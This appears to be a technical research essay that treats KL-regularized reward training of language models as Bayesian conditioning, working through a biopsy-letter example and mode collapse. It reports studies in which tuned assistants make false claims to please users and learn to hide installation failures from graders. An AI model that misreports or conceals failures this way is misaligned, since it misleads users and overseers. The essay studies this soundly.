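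Wang and colleagues tested the transformed reward on a small version of Google's PaLM 2, using Anthropic's public comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. For harmlessness, the reference was a canned reply such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, it was the estimated 85th percentile of rewards among the starting model's own responses. They trained models with a range of penalties and compared them at equal KL divergence from the starting model. The transformed reward did better at every level, according to both a larger PaLM 2 model and a separate reward model not used in training. Models trained with it produced fewer responses with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. They also formatted answers as lists and told people to consult a professional less often, two habits that the raw reward encouraged.

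Their ablation on helpfulness bears more directly on the event. Subtracting the reference reward without applying log σ made no difference, as the formula predicts. Applying log σ with zero in place of the reference did worse than the raw reward. Zero is an arbitrary point on the reward scale whose meaning varies by prompt, so the response has no definite answer to beat. This fits the view that the transformation works because G is well defined, though a reward that levels off at a sensible height might help for reasons unrelated to Bayes' rule. Under the separate reward model, a helpful response won if it scored above the 85th percentile of the starting model's responses, which is close to the event that training had conditioned on. The PaLM 2 comparisons are the more independent test because they used random responses from the starting model.

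In either approach, a learned reward model usually replaces the rater, and its approval is a different event from anyone else's. Pandey and colleagues' model beat the reference answers in Anthropic's dialogues 95 percent of the time according to the reward model used in training, but 74 percent according to a separate language model. A model trained with DPO on the human choices won 55 percent of the time according to the reward model and 67 percent according to the language model. A posterior conditional on the reward model's approval can therefore be a poor guide to the language model's approval.

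### Rewarding the logarithm of an estimate

Hubinger and colleagues recommend a more direct way to specify the event. A person estimates the probability that an output has some yes-or-no property, and the developer uses the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. If the person thinks a letter is 80 percent likely to be accurate, the letter gets a weight of 0.8 at β = 1. The optimum is then the base model conditioned on accuracy, with the person's estimates as the likelihoods. The event is the letter's accuracy rather than somebody's approval of it, but errors in the estimates carry over to the posterior.

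When several people give estimates, it matters whether the developer averages them before or after taking the logarithm. Suppose one person gives a letter a 0.9 probability of being accurate and another gives it 0.1. If training uses the logarithm of a randomly chosen person's estimate, the expected reward is the average of the two logarithms, and the letter's weight is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. If the developer averages the estimates before taking the logarithm, the weight is 0.5. Only the second weight is the probability that the letter is accurate according to a randomly chosen person.

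When nobody can supply probabilities, Hubinger and colleagues suggest at least keeping the reward bounded, because this limits the size of the update. But even if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, tuning at β = 0.1 can change the odds between two texts by a factor of 22,000, so a bound does little to limit the update when β is small. The bound also guarantees that some event fits the formula, but doesn't identify that event.

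### A large batch with a high average

One event from probability theory works for an ordinary numerical reward, with no logarithm and no reference answer. The event is that n texts, drawn independently from the base model, have an average reward of at least t, where t is above the base model's average. The Gibbs conditioning principle states that, given this event, the distribution of any one of the texts approaches π* as n grows, with β set so that the expected reward under π* equals t. Van Campenhout and Cover proved a version of this in 1981, and Csiszár proved a more general one in 1984.

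Rolls of a fair die illustrate the principle. Let the reward be the number shown, which averages 3.5, and suppose that a very large number of rolls happened to average at least 4.5. Many combinations of faces would produce that average, but nearly all the probability is on combinations close to one particular mix:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of rolls | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

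Each face is about 1.45 times as common as the one below it, so this is the exponential formula with β = 2.7. This mix has the smallest KL divergence from the fair die of any distribution with an average of at least 4.5. The exponential therefore follows from a condition on the average, whereas Levine's definition of O assumes it. The threshold also determines β, so β is no longer a free setting.

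The principle requires independent draws from the same distribution and a threshold strictly between the base model's average reward and the highest reward available. If there are infinitely many texts, the average of exp(r/β) must also be finite for values of β around the one required. The result holds only for a fixed number of texts in a growing batch. Any few of them behave almost like independent draws from π*, but the whole batch does not, because its texts share the constraint on their average reward.

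The batch has two weaknesses as an interpretation of tuning. First, the event is extremely rare, and its probability shrinks exponentially as the batch grows. Even with only 100 rolls of a fair die, the average reaches 4.5 less than once in 50 million attempts, and developers never keep drawing batches until one scores high enough. Second, the event is a property of the whole batch rather than of a single text. A poor text can appear in a high-scoring batch because other texts made up for it, so the tuned probability is a credence about what a text says given that it came from an unusually good collection. This explains why π* leaves some probability on bad answers, but few people who ask how probable a good answer is have such a collection in mind.

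Developers do run a related procedure, best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the output of best-of-N is asymptotically close to the KL-constrained optimum when that optimum treats the symbols of a text as independent. N has to grow exponentially with the length of the text. The symbols in one long text then have a role similar to that of the texts in the batch. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the approach to sources with memory, again by analyzing how the average reward behaves in rare cases. "This response was the best of N" is an observable event, and these results show that the posterior given that event is close to π* in the limit. For a short reply and a modest N, the posterior can differ from π*.

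### Evidence with a strength but no name

All these proposals are attempts to find an event we can describe. Work on uncertain evidence suggests that we may not need one. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey considered someone who sees a piece of cloth by candlelight and becomes more confident that it is green, without learning any proposition she could state. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, represented such cases by likelihood ratios alone. If the glimpse was four times as probable for green cloth as for blue, the odds of green against blue rise by a factor of four, regardless of how probable the glimpse itself was.

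This view fits the formula for π* well. The constant c, which caused trouble in the bare definition of O, does not appear in the formula, and the reward can be unbounded as long as Z is finite. Fan's term "pseudo-likelihood" for exp(r/β) suggests something similar. On this view, reward training specifies how strongly the model should favor one text over another, but not where the evidence comes from.

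But a likelihood ratio of four means that some event was four times as probable in one case as in the other. In the candlelight example, that event is a visual experience that occurred. For a tuned model, it would have to be an event that depended on which text was drawn, such as a nod from someone who had read it. If the ratio comes from how often raters approve, their approval is such an event. There is no such event if a developer picked the reward scale because training was stable at that setting, and calling the weights "uncertain evidence" only renames them. I think Pearl's method still requires an event, even though it lets us leave that event undescribed.

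Jeffrey's and Pearl's methods also differ when an update is repeated. Jeffrey's rule takes the new probabilities as its input, so setting "benign" to 0.63 a second time changes nothing. Pearl's method takes the ratio as its input, so applying a ratio of four twice moves "benign" from 0.30 to 0.63 and then to 0.87. Reward training behaves like Pearl's method, and β controls how many times it applies the ratio.

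### What β counts

With log approval as the reward, the weight on a text x is p(approval|x)^(1/β), so β = 1/50 stood for approval by 50 independent raters, and β = 0.1 stands for approval by ten. At β = 0.1, the odds of "benign" rise by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, and its probability goes from 0.30 to 0.999998. Ten raters would unanimously approve about 3 percent of the base model's letters, and nearly all of those say "benign".

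β has this meaning only because a log probability has a natural scale. With β = 2, the weight is the square root of the approval probability, and "half a rater approves" describes no ordinary event. Wang and colleagues introduce the exponent 1/β simply as a way to control the strength of the reweighting. Pandey and colleagues' theorem needs the same constant in two places, once where the reward model is fitted to raters' choices and once in the KL penalty. If a developer fits the reward model with a constant of 1 and then trains with β = 0.1, the optimum uses their goodness probability to the tenth power.

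The reader who compared weak penalties to seeing "50 of each RL example" was therefore right about the arithmetic. The person who replied in that discussion agreed that training approaches a Bayesian update only in the limit of many steps. This is a separate issue, because at β = 1/50 even a network that reached the optimum exactly would count each approval 50 times.

Whether that is a mistake depends on which proposition we condition on. A credence of 0.999998 about what a letter says can be correct given that ten raters approve it, but given one rater's approval it should be 0.63. Similarly, 50 copies of a document in a training set are legitimate evidence if 50 people wrote the same thing independently, but misleading if one person wrote it once.

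Even the first answer requires the ten verdicts to be independent once the text is fixed. Wang and colleagues state this assumption when they add the transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding them multiplies the two probabilities and so conditions on a response being good in both respects. In their example, one answer beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each property, and another does so 45 percent of the time on one and 99 percent on the other. The raw rewards have the same sum for both answers, but the transformed sum favors the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 (0.81/0.4455). Setting β to 0.1 is the same operation with one property counted ten times, which makes independence much harder to defend.

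There are two reasons why the approval probability for the "benign" letter might be 0.80. Raters may disagree, with 80 percent of them approving it. Ten raters drawn at random then give independent verdicts, and the probability that all ten approve is 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. Alternatively, all raters may follow the same guideline, and the developer may be 80 percent sure that the guideline allows the letter. All raters then give the same verdict, so the probability that all ten approve is 0.80. If the 0.20 for "malignant" also reflects uncertainty about the shared guideline, ten approvals provide no more evidence than one, and the posterior should stay at 0.63. A reward model's 0.80 can combine both kinds of uncertainty, and data with one verdict per comparison can't separate them.

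The same problem is clearer when the reward is the logarithm of a person's probability estimate. Even if someone is only 80 percent sure that a letter is accurate, the letter is either accurate or not, and it can't be accurate ten times over. Only β = 1 gives the base model conditioned on accuracy.

A small β also magnifies errors in the reward. Suppose the reward model gives a letter an 88 percent chance of approval, but raters actually approve it 80 percent of the time. At β = 1, the error raises the letter's odds against a correctly scored rival by a factor of 1.1. At β = 0.1, it raises them by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. The exponent compounds the same mistake ten times, whereas ten real raters would each have judged the letter separately.

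## What conditioning on approval does to statements about the world

The raters in the biopsy example read letters and never examine the tissue. Tuning on their approval still raises the probability that the model writes "benign" from 0.30 to 0.63. The formula for π* refers only to texts and rewards, so we need a separate symbol for the biopsy result to ask whether this is a change of belief about the growth.

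Call the result w, the text x and approval O. For a fixed text, Bayes' rule gives

p(w|x,O) = p(w|x)·p(O|x,w) / p(O|x)

If approval depends on the text alone, then p(O|x,w) equals p(O|x), the two cancel, and

p(w|x,O) = p(w|x)

Once we have read a letter, learning that a rater approved it gives us no further information about the growth. Conditioning on approval changes the frequency of each text, which becomes p(x|O). The tuned model writes the pleasing statement more often, but the tuning provides no evidence about whether the statement is true.

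### A pile of letters and the next patient

Approval can still be informative about w if we don't yet know what the letter says. Suppose doctors who had seen the results wrote 1,000 letters and reported every result correctly. Raters who like good news approve 380 of them, and 240 of those concern patients with benign growths. The probability that the patient in an approved letter has a benign growth, p(w = benign|O), is therefore 0.63. The raters have selected patients without meaning to, because each letter matches its patient's result.

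Now let the tuned model write to a new patient without access to the result. The chance that this patient's growth is benign is still 0.30, assuming that the doctors' patients were typical. The model writes "benign" with probability 0.63 whatever the tissue is like, so its letter is true with probability

0.63 × 0.30 + 0.37 × 0.70 = 0.45

The base model's letters would be true with probability 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.58. Tuning has made the statements less accurate, although no one has learned anything new about the tissue. The 0.63 is correct as a prediction about approved letters, but as a credence about this patient's growth it is about twice as high as it should be.

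### Three graders

What the grader knows determines how far the tuned probability moves and in which direction. The table compares three graders at β = 1, with log approval as the reward. In every row, the model writes without seeing the result, and 0.30 is a reasonable credence that the growth is benign.

| Grader | Approves "benign" | Approves "malignant" | Tuned probability of "benign" | Chance that an approved "benign" letter is true |
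|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes good news | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Wrongly 80 percent sure that the growth is benign | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Knows the result | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.155 | 1 |

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured something close to the good-news case. They used a simulated shop in which an assistant describes products to a customer who can see only the prices. They told the assistant that the cheapest of three products had the feature the customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information about the feature. They compared Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF aimed at user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information, the share of answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9 to 84.5 percent. When it had been told that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8 to 67.9 percent.

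Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the feature in a multiple-choice format and took the probability of its first answer token as its internal belief. The model's claims had changed much more than these answers, so they concluded that it had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it. We would expect this from the identity p(w|x,O) = p(w|x), but their measure of belief is itself an output probability of a tuned model, so it is safer to conclude only that two outputs about the same fact diverged.

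The grader with the false belief wants the letter to be correct. She approves each letter with the probability she gives to its being correct. Her belief doesn't vary with the actual result, so her approval depends only on the text. Training on her approval produces the same model as training on the good-news grader's, so we can't tell from the model's probabilities which grader trained it. We could tell the graders apart by showing both of them the pathology report, because only the one with the false belief would change her verdicts.

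*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general model of such a grader. She sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whatever has the higher expected value under that belief. Lang and colleagues prove that if events fully determine what she observes and RLHF has unlimited comparisons to learn from, it favors the policy that looks best to her. In their example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the grader takes a lack of error messages as a sign that the installation worked, the assistant learns to hide failures, which they call deceptive inflation. This can happen even if the grader doesn't want to be deceived, because she is wrong about what she can't see.

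The grader who knows the result approves a letter exactly when it is true. One might expect truthful grading to restore the credence of 0.30, but Bayes' rule gives

p("benign"|O) = (0.30 × 0.30) / (0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70) = 0.09/0.58 = 0.155

In 100 letters, the model correctly writes "benign" 9 times and "malignant" 49 times, and the grader rejects the other 42 letters. The calculation uses 0.30 twice, as the frequency with which the model writes "benign" and as the chance that "benign" is true, so odds of 3 to 7 become 9 to 49. If the base model were flat, writing each word equally often, the calculation would use 0.30 only once, and the tuned probability of "benign" would be 0.30.

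In this case approval does carry information about the growth, but only about cases where a blind guess matched the result. Such matches are more common when the result is the one the model usually guesses. If the doctors who had seen the results wrote the letters, the same grader would approve all of them, and the share saying "benign" would stay at 0.30. So truthful grading distorts the credence only when the writers guess.

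Most real graders have partial knowledge. The tuned probability is 0.18 if the grader judges correctly nine times in ten, whatever the result, and stays at 0.30 if the grader judges correctly half the time.

### Accuracy without calibration

The 0.155 is a poor credence, but the model that outputs it makes more true statements than it did before tuning. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) studies this kind of training, in which a developer collects attempts, keeps the successful ones and trains a model to imitate them. He proves that exact imitation of successes never lowers the success rate. In the biopsy example, the share of true letters rises from 0.58 to 0.64, though writing "malignant" every time would raise it to 0.70.

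He also shows that, for a single decision, the relative improvement equals the variance of the success rates across the options divided by the square of their average. Here the variance is 0.0336 and the average is 0.58, so the improvement is 10 percent. When the options succeed at nearly the same rate, conditioning on success does very little. In Russo's example, an agent picks each of two options half the time, and they succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. After conditioning on success, the agent picks them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005 and closes 1 percent of the gap to always picking the better option.

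In that example, the tuned probabilities equal the success rates only because the starting odds are even and the rates sum to 1, as in the earlier case of a flat base model.

### Average reward and average likelihood

So far the reward has been a fixed number for each text. If the grader knows the result, the same text can earn different rewards. A letter that says "benign" earns 1 if the growth is benign and 0 if it isn't. The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then differs from the distribution obtained by conditioning on the optimality event O.

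The penalized objective contains the expected reward, so only each text's average reward matters, and the optimum weights a text by

exp(E[r|x]/β)

Conditioning gives O a probability proportional to exp(r/β) for each actual reward, and then averages over the rewards that the text might earn. Its weight is

E[exp(r/β)|x]

Reinforcement learning exponentiates the average, and conditioning averages the exponentials. For the letters, the average rewards are 0.30 for "benign" and 0.70 for "malignant". At β = 0.1, reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of "benign" by exp(−4), or 0.018. Conditioning multiplies them by

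(0.30·e¹⁰ + 0.70) / (0.70·e¹⁰ + 0.30) ≈ 0.43

| β | "Benign" under KL-regularized RL | "Benign" under conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| 1 | 22.3% | 22.8% |
| 0.5 | 16.1% | 18.6% |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | 15.7% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 15.5% |

As β shrinks, conditioning approaches the strict truth filter's 15.5 percent, while reinforcement learning approaches zero because always writing "malignant" has the highest average reward. None of the figures is the 30 percent credence, though both methods stay close to it when β is large, only because they barely change the base model.

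The near-agreement at β = 1 is partly due to the choice of numbers. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, conditioning acts approximately as if each text's average reward had a bonus equal to the variance of its reward divided by 2β. Both letters have a variance of 0.21, so their bonuses cancel. The bonuses would differ if a bold letter received a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability and an evasive letter always received 0.5. Reinforcement learning would leave their relative odds unchanged at any β. Conditioning would favor the bold letter by a factor of 1.13 at β = 1 and 74 at β = 0.1, because a collection of texts selected for turning out well contains too many guesses that happened to be right.

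Tolpin illustrates the difference with a single decision. Two actions lead to separate end states, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities r₁ and r₂ and 0 otherwise. Entropy-regularized reinforcement learning weights the actions by exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). Conditioning on an optimality variable weights them by r₁e + 1 − r₁ and r₂e + 1 − r₂. The biopsy table uses the same calculation with base odds of 3 to 7 and a variable β. Tolpin also identifies the conditioning objective with a standard measure in the study of risk, the logarithm of the average exponentiated return. Researchers in that field use it deliberately to change how an agent trades off good and bad luck, but conditioning on optimality introduces the same attitude to risk whether or not it is intended.

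This qualifies two earlier results. Supervised training on the base model's samples, weighted by exp(r/β), has the same optimum as KL-penalized reinforcement learning only if each text has a fixed reward. If the reward varies, supervised training averages the weights, which gives the conditioning formula. At β = 0.1, it would write "benign" 15.5 percent of the time, compared with 0.8 percent for reinforcement learning. Using the logarithm of a yes-or-no check as the reward gives a strict filter only if the text alone determines the result of the check. If a letter's truth depends on unseen tissue, a large penalty for false letters nearly eliminates "benign" under reinforcement learning, reducing its probability to 0.8 percent with a penalty of 10 and β = 1.

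A developer can get the conditioning result from reinforcement learning by rewarding the logarithm of an estimated probability of truth, as Hubinger and colleagues recommend. With estimates of 0.30 and 0.70 for the two letters and β = 1, the optimal policy assigns "benign" a probability of 15.5 percent. If the developer uses the estimate itself as the reward, that probability is 22.3 percent.

### Optimism about chance

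When an agent acts over several steps, chance events occur between its actions. Levine shows that exact conditioning on optimality changes the probabilities of both those events and the agent's choices.

Suppose an agent can take a guaranteed reward of 1 or a lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.01 and nothing otherwise. It initially chooses each half the time, and β = 1. The ticket's average reward is 0.1, so after KL-regularized reinforcement learning the agent chooses it 29 percent of the time. Conditioning on the outcome being "optimal" instead gives the ticket a weight of 0.01·e¹⁰ + 0.99, or about 221, against 2.7 for the guaranteed reward, so the agent chooses the ticket 98.8 percent of the time. Conditioning also changes the probability that the ticket wins, given that the agent took it, from 1 percent to 220.3/221.3, or 99.6 percent.

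The 99.6 percent is a correct answer to a question about the past, namely how often the ticket won among the attempts that a reward-based filter would keep. It is a disastrous forecast for someone about to buy a ticket. Levine traces the problem to the rule for valuing an action:

value of action = reward + log E[exp(value of next state)]

One very good next state can dominate this average even if it is improbable and the others are terrible. In effect, he says, the agent assumes it can change the probabilities of outcomes, with a penalty that grows as it moves further from the true ones. On that assumption, it makes sense to rule out rare but extremely bad outcomes. No agent can do that in reality, so the resulting policy takes risks it shouldn't.

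His repair is to hold the chances fixed. Instead of using the exact posterior, he searches for the closest distribution in which the starting state and every chance event keep their true probabilities and only the agent's choices vary. The rule becomes

value of action = reward + E[value of next state]

which is ordinary reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. It is still variational inference, of the kind called structured because the search covers only distributions with a prescribed form. But the gap between the objective and the log probability of O can no longer close. For the lottery ticket, the best policy remains at a divergence of about 4.1 from the exact posterior, because the posterior includes a belief about the draw that no policy can make true.

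So KL-regularized reinforcement learning departs from Bayes' rule here to avoid a false belief. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) also identifies chance as the source of the mismatch. It finds that two standard kinds of inference, one for the most probable course of events and the other for the most probable course of actions, match planning when the consequences of actions are certain but differ from it otherwise.

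Decision transformers, which condition on a requested reward, can make the same error. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a simple gambling problem with three actions, each appearing a third of the time in the training data. Models that condition on a high return fail on this problem even with infinite data, because some high returns came from luck and the models imitate the actions that preceded them.

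### What training holds fixed for a language model

When a language model chooses a token, that token is added to the text with certainty. Russo uses text generation as his example of a setting in which conditioning on success selects no "lucky draws" from the environment. That is correct if success depends only on the finished text. If success also depends on the tissue, a guess that turns out to be right is a lucky draw, which is why 0.155 isn't the credence.

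Chance also enters through text that the model doesn't write, such as users' messages and the output of tools. In ordinary reward training, the optimization can't change how probable this text is, but it can change the probability of text that the model writes, even if that text describes the same facts.

Suppose a model consults a pathology database before writing the letter, and its raters like good news. The database returns "benign" 30 percent of the time before and after tuning. If the base model never writes a letter that contradicts the database's report, neither does the optimum, so the letters stay accurate. Now suppose the model has no database and writes the pathology report itself before the letter. Tuning then affects the report as well as the letter. The tuned model writes a benign report 63 percent of the time, and every letter is consistent with its report. The reports look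 like observations, but how often they are benign depends partly on the raters' preference for good news.

This distinction also matters for the coin test by Marks and colleagues, in which a model continued a user's message and, 88 percent of the time, made the coin land on the side that led to a harmless task. In training, users write such messages, so reward training holds them fixed. In the test, the model wrote the continuation itself, and the objective did not specify what probability it should give each side. The model's bias toward the harmless task is therefore compatible with Levine's repair, which protects chance events only when the environment supplies them.

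Supervised training on every token of approved conversations would make a model overestimate how often tools return convenient results, because a conversation is more likely to be approved if a tool happened to return one. A developer can avoid this by training only on the tokens that the model wrote, but the model would still imitate actions that worked because of luck, such as buying the lottery ticket. So this remedy corrects the model's forecasts of chance events but not its choices, whereas Levine's remedy corrects both.

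### A model's own words as evidence

A false statement can also affect the text that follows it. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) shows how a model that predicts experts well can make errors because of its own earlier outputs when it acts in their place.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, without seeing the location, correctly learns that each box has a probability of one half and that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. If the model then picks box 1 at random and treats this choice like the expert's, it becomes certain that box 1 contains the prize, even though the right probability is still one half.

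Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They solve it with the distinction in causal reasoning between observing an event and bringing it about. An expert's choice depends on the prize's location, so it is evidence about that location. A model's random choice doesn't depend on the location, so the model should treat it as an intervention and learn only from the box's contents.

In a longer test, an imitator chose repeatedly among five slot machines. The expert in its model chose the best machine 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. Imitators that treated their own choices as evidence tended to repeat them, and in two of the three runs shown they settled on the wrong machine. Imitators that treated their own choices as interventions found the best machine in all three of their runs.

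The biopsy letter has the same structure. Doctors write "benign" because they have seen a benign result, so in the training letters the word is strong evidence that the growth is benign, and "no further treatment is needed" usually follows. A model that doesn't know the result and draws "benign" at random will tend to continue the same way, so its later sentences rely on a result that nobody reported. This problem exists before reward training, but approval makes it worse by raising the chance that the growth is malignant and the letter says "benign" from 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 to 0.70 × 0.63 = 0.44. The identity p(w|x,O) = p(w|x) doesn't prevent this, because it preserves the strong link between word and result in the doctors' letters, and that link doesn't hold for a word that the model chose.

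Ortega and colleagues make a related objection to conditioning on a goal. If the final outcome depends partly on a hidden fact, then acting as though the outcome had already been good implies something about that fact. That implication can be false, because the developer chose the good outcome rather than observing it. With the grader who knows the result, assuming approval lowers the probability of a benign growth from 0.30 to 0.155 before anyone has graded anything.

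For a language model, they treat a user's tokens as observations and the model's own tokens as interventions. A standard network receives both as the same kind of symbol, so it has to learn the difference in training. They propose letting the model act and then training it with log loss on what an informed expert would have done next. A fixed collection of experts' texts isn't enough, because it doesn't show what the expert would do after the model makes a mistake.

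Reward training uses the model's own samples, which should help if the grader knows the facts. If the model guesses "benign" and then advises skipping treatment, the advice would be wrong 70 percent of the time, and that grader would mark it down. A grader who sees only the letter would more likely reward the advice for being consistent with the diagnosis.

Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when what the model observes reveals most of the hidden information. A prompt that includes the pathology report, for example, leaves the model little to infer from its own words. The effect disappears if no hidden factor influenced the experts' choices. The risk is greatest for letters about results the model hasn't seen.

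### Recovering the credence

The tuned probability of "benign" isn't a credence about the growth in any of these cases, but we may be able to calculate one from it. The calculation requires the reward, β and the base model's probabilities, and it depends on the grader.

When raters like good news, tuning multiplies the base model's odds about the growth by a known factor. Dividing the tuned odds of 12 to 7 by the likelihood ratio of 4 recovers the base model's odds of 3 to 7, which are about the growth to the extent that the training letters are accurate. A saved copy of the base model would give the corresponding probability, 0.30, directly.

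With a grader who knows the result, the information is in the change from the base model. Let q be the probability that the growth is benign, and let the reward be 1 for a true letter and 0 for a false one. The average rewards of the two letters then differ by q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. The optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning multiplies the odds by exp((2q − 1)/β), so

q = ½ + (β/2)·log(tuned odds / base odds)

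At β = 0.1, the tuned probability of "benign" is 0.8 percent. The ratio of the tuned odds to the base odds is 0.018, and its logarithm is −4, so q = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.30. If the developer instead trained the model to imitate only true letters, that ratio is already q/(1 − q), and the tuned probability of 15.5 percent again gives q = 0.30.

This recovery works even if the base model was wrong about the growth. If it had written "benign" half the time, the formula would still return 0.30, because that figure now comes from the grader's verdicts on the training cases. Reward training does add information about the world here, but nobody can read it from the tuned probability alone.

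An error in any of the three inputs makes the result wrong. In the example, taking β to be 0.2 would give a q of 0.10, and taking it to be 0.05 would give 0.40. The base model must be the version that the KL penalty used. If someone used an earlier version that wrote "benign" half the time, the estimate would fall from 0.30 to 0.26 at β = 0.1, but at β = 1 it would fall to −0.12, which isn't a probability. When β is large, the reward changes the tuned model only slightly, and the calculation has to magnify that change, along with any error in the base model.

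The reward is the hardest input to know. Suppose a grader who knows the result gives 1 for truth and adds 0.4 for good news. Both letters then have an average reward of 0.7, and tuning changes nothing at any β. Someone who assumed the reward was for truth alone would calculate q as 0.50. We can infer only the sum of the two rewards from the tuned model, so separating them requires information about the grader.

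Lang and colleagues study a version of this problem in which the developer knows the grader's belief and takes it into account. They prove that the grader's choices then sometimes determine her values up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases some ambiguity remains however many comparisons she makes. Even when her values are clear, her verdicts may contain no information about the facts. If a developer knows that a grader is 80 percent sure a growth is benign, whatever the tissue shows, he can work out that she wants true letters, but he needs other evidence to estimate the chance that the growth is benign.

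## Do trained models reach the posterior?

We can recover a credence from a tuned probability only if the tuned model is the posterior π*, or close to it. Training adjusts a network in many small steps, and where it ends up depends on the algorithm, the length of the run and how the code estimates the KL penalty. To tell whether a model has missed π*, we first need to know what π* looks like.

### The optimum can be narrow

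Tuned models often give less varied answers than their base models, and the training objective itself can be the cause. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that the exact optimum is often narrow, "even with unlimited compute, high quality data, and perfect optimization".

Their argument uses the odds form, which in logarithms is the sum of the base model's log odds and the reward difference divided by β. Ideally, every text with a high reward would also have a high probability, but either term can prevent this.

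If the base model gives two texts the same probability, their relative probability in the posterior depends only on β and the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one text more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. A reward model rarely gives two good answers the same score, so nearly all the probability goes to the one with the highest score.

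If two answers have equal rewards, as when an automatic check gives 1 to every correct answer, their relative odds at the optimum are the same as in the base model. Suppose a problem has two correct proofs, and the base model's log probability for the second is lower by 20, which can easily happen with long texts. The first proof is then about 500 million times as probable as the second in both. Lowering β takes probability from wrong proofs but leaves these odds unchanged. At β = 0.001, an extra reward of only 0.02 for the second proof would make the two equally probable at the optimum.

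When options differ in both reward and base probability, β determines which one the formula favors. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a choice among 100 options with two high-reward groups. The first had a reward of 0.75 and a base log probability of about −4.05, and the second had a reward of 1 and a base log probability of about −5.95. The formula makes them equally probable at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.13. It favors the first by 1.3 to 1 at β = 0.15, the second by 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.10, and the second by about 10 billion to 1 at β = 0.01. In the simulation, the preference switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10, as the formula predicts.

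*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof correctly shows that the optimum assigns nonzero probability to every answer the base model might give. But that probability could be 10⁻⁴³, and no user would ever see an answer that unlikely.

This affects how one could test the RLHF conditioning hypothesis of Hubinger and colleagues. A loss of diversity doesn't by itself show that training has departed from the Bayesian limit, because conditioning can also remove diversity. Approval by ten independent raters raised the probability of "benign" to 0.999998, so a model that always seems to write "benign" could still be almost exactly at the posterior. To detect a departure, one has to compare the model with π* at the β that training used, because a comparison with the base model can't separate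 the effect of conditioning from that of a departure.

### An experiment that missed its target

In a 2026 summary of their work, GX-Chen and colleagues describe collapse as "the natural result of correctly matching the optimal target distribution", but one of their experiments fits this description poorly.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, to produce a random integer that is either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format, and anything else earned 0. They repeated the training with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the ordinary runs settled on a single answer, and for most of those it was "1", which the base model favors.

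Since both answers have the same reward, the optimum keeps the base model's odds between them at every β. A run that writes only "1" is therefore at the optimum only if the base model almost never writes "2". The runs that settled on "2" missed the optimum, because "1" is more probable there in every run, so at least part of this collapse came from training.

The same kind of training can reach the target in a simpler setting. Another of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations adjusted 100 probabilities directly, without a language model, and two equally rewarded options kept their base odds of 15 to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) reports a similar simulation with two equally rewarded groups of actions. It used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers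 to a prompt and scores each one relative to the others. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β tested.

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. They pick a threshold for a good answer and find the good answer z that the base model considers most probable. Every good answer x then receives the reward

r(z) + β·[log π₀(z) − log π₀(x)]

The last term cancels the base model's probability for x, so at the optimum every good answer is as probable as z. In the experiment with 1 and 2, many runs then gave the two answers almost equally often. On creative questions, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 4.1 or 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, depending on the penalty, compared with 3.9 to 4.0 after training with two standard methods. A diversity measure based on similarity of meaning showed no such gain.

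In Bayesian terms, the remedy replaces the base model with a flat prior over good answers. The tuned probabilities lose the base model's information about which good answers are more typical, so they are not a conditional prediction from the base model.

### How training favors the leading answer

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation for collapse beyond the target. They consider an idealized model that has one adjustable score per outcome and follows the gradient of expected reward, with no KL penalty. An outcome's score rises at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. The log odds between outcomes i and j therefore change at the rate

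pᵢ·aᵢ − pⱼ·aⱼ

where p is the probability and a is the advantage. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains faster because the model samples it more often. (The paper's abstract mentions only the reward difference, but the result for equal rewards depends on the probabilities.)

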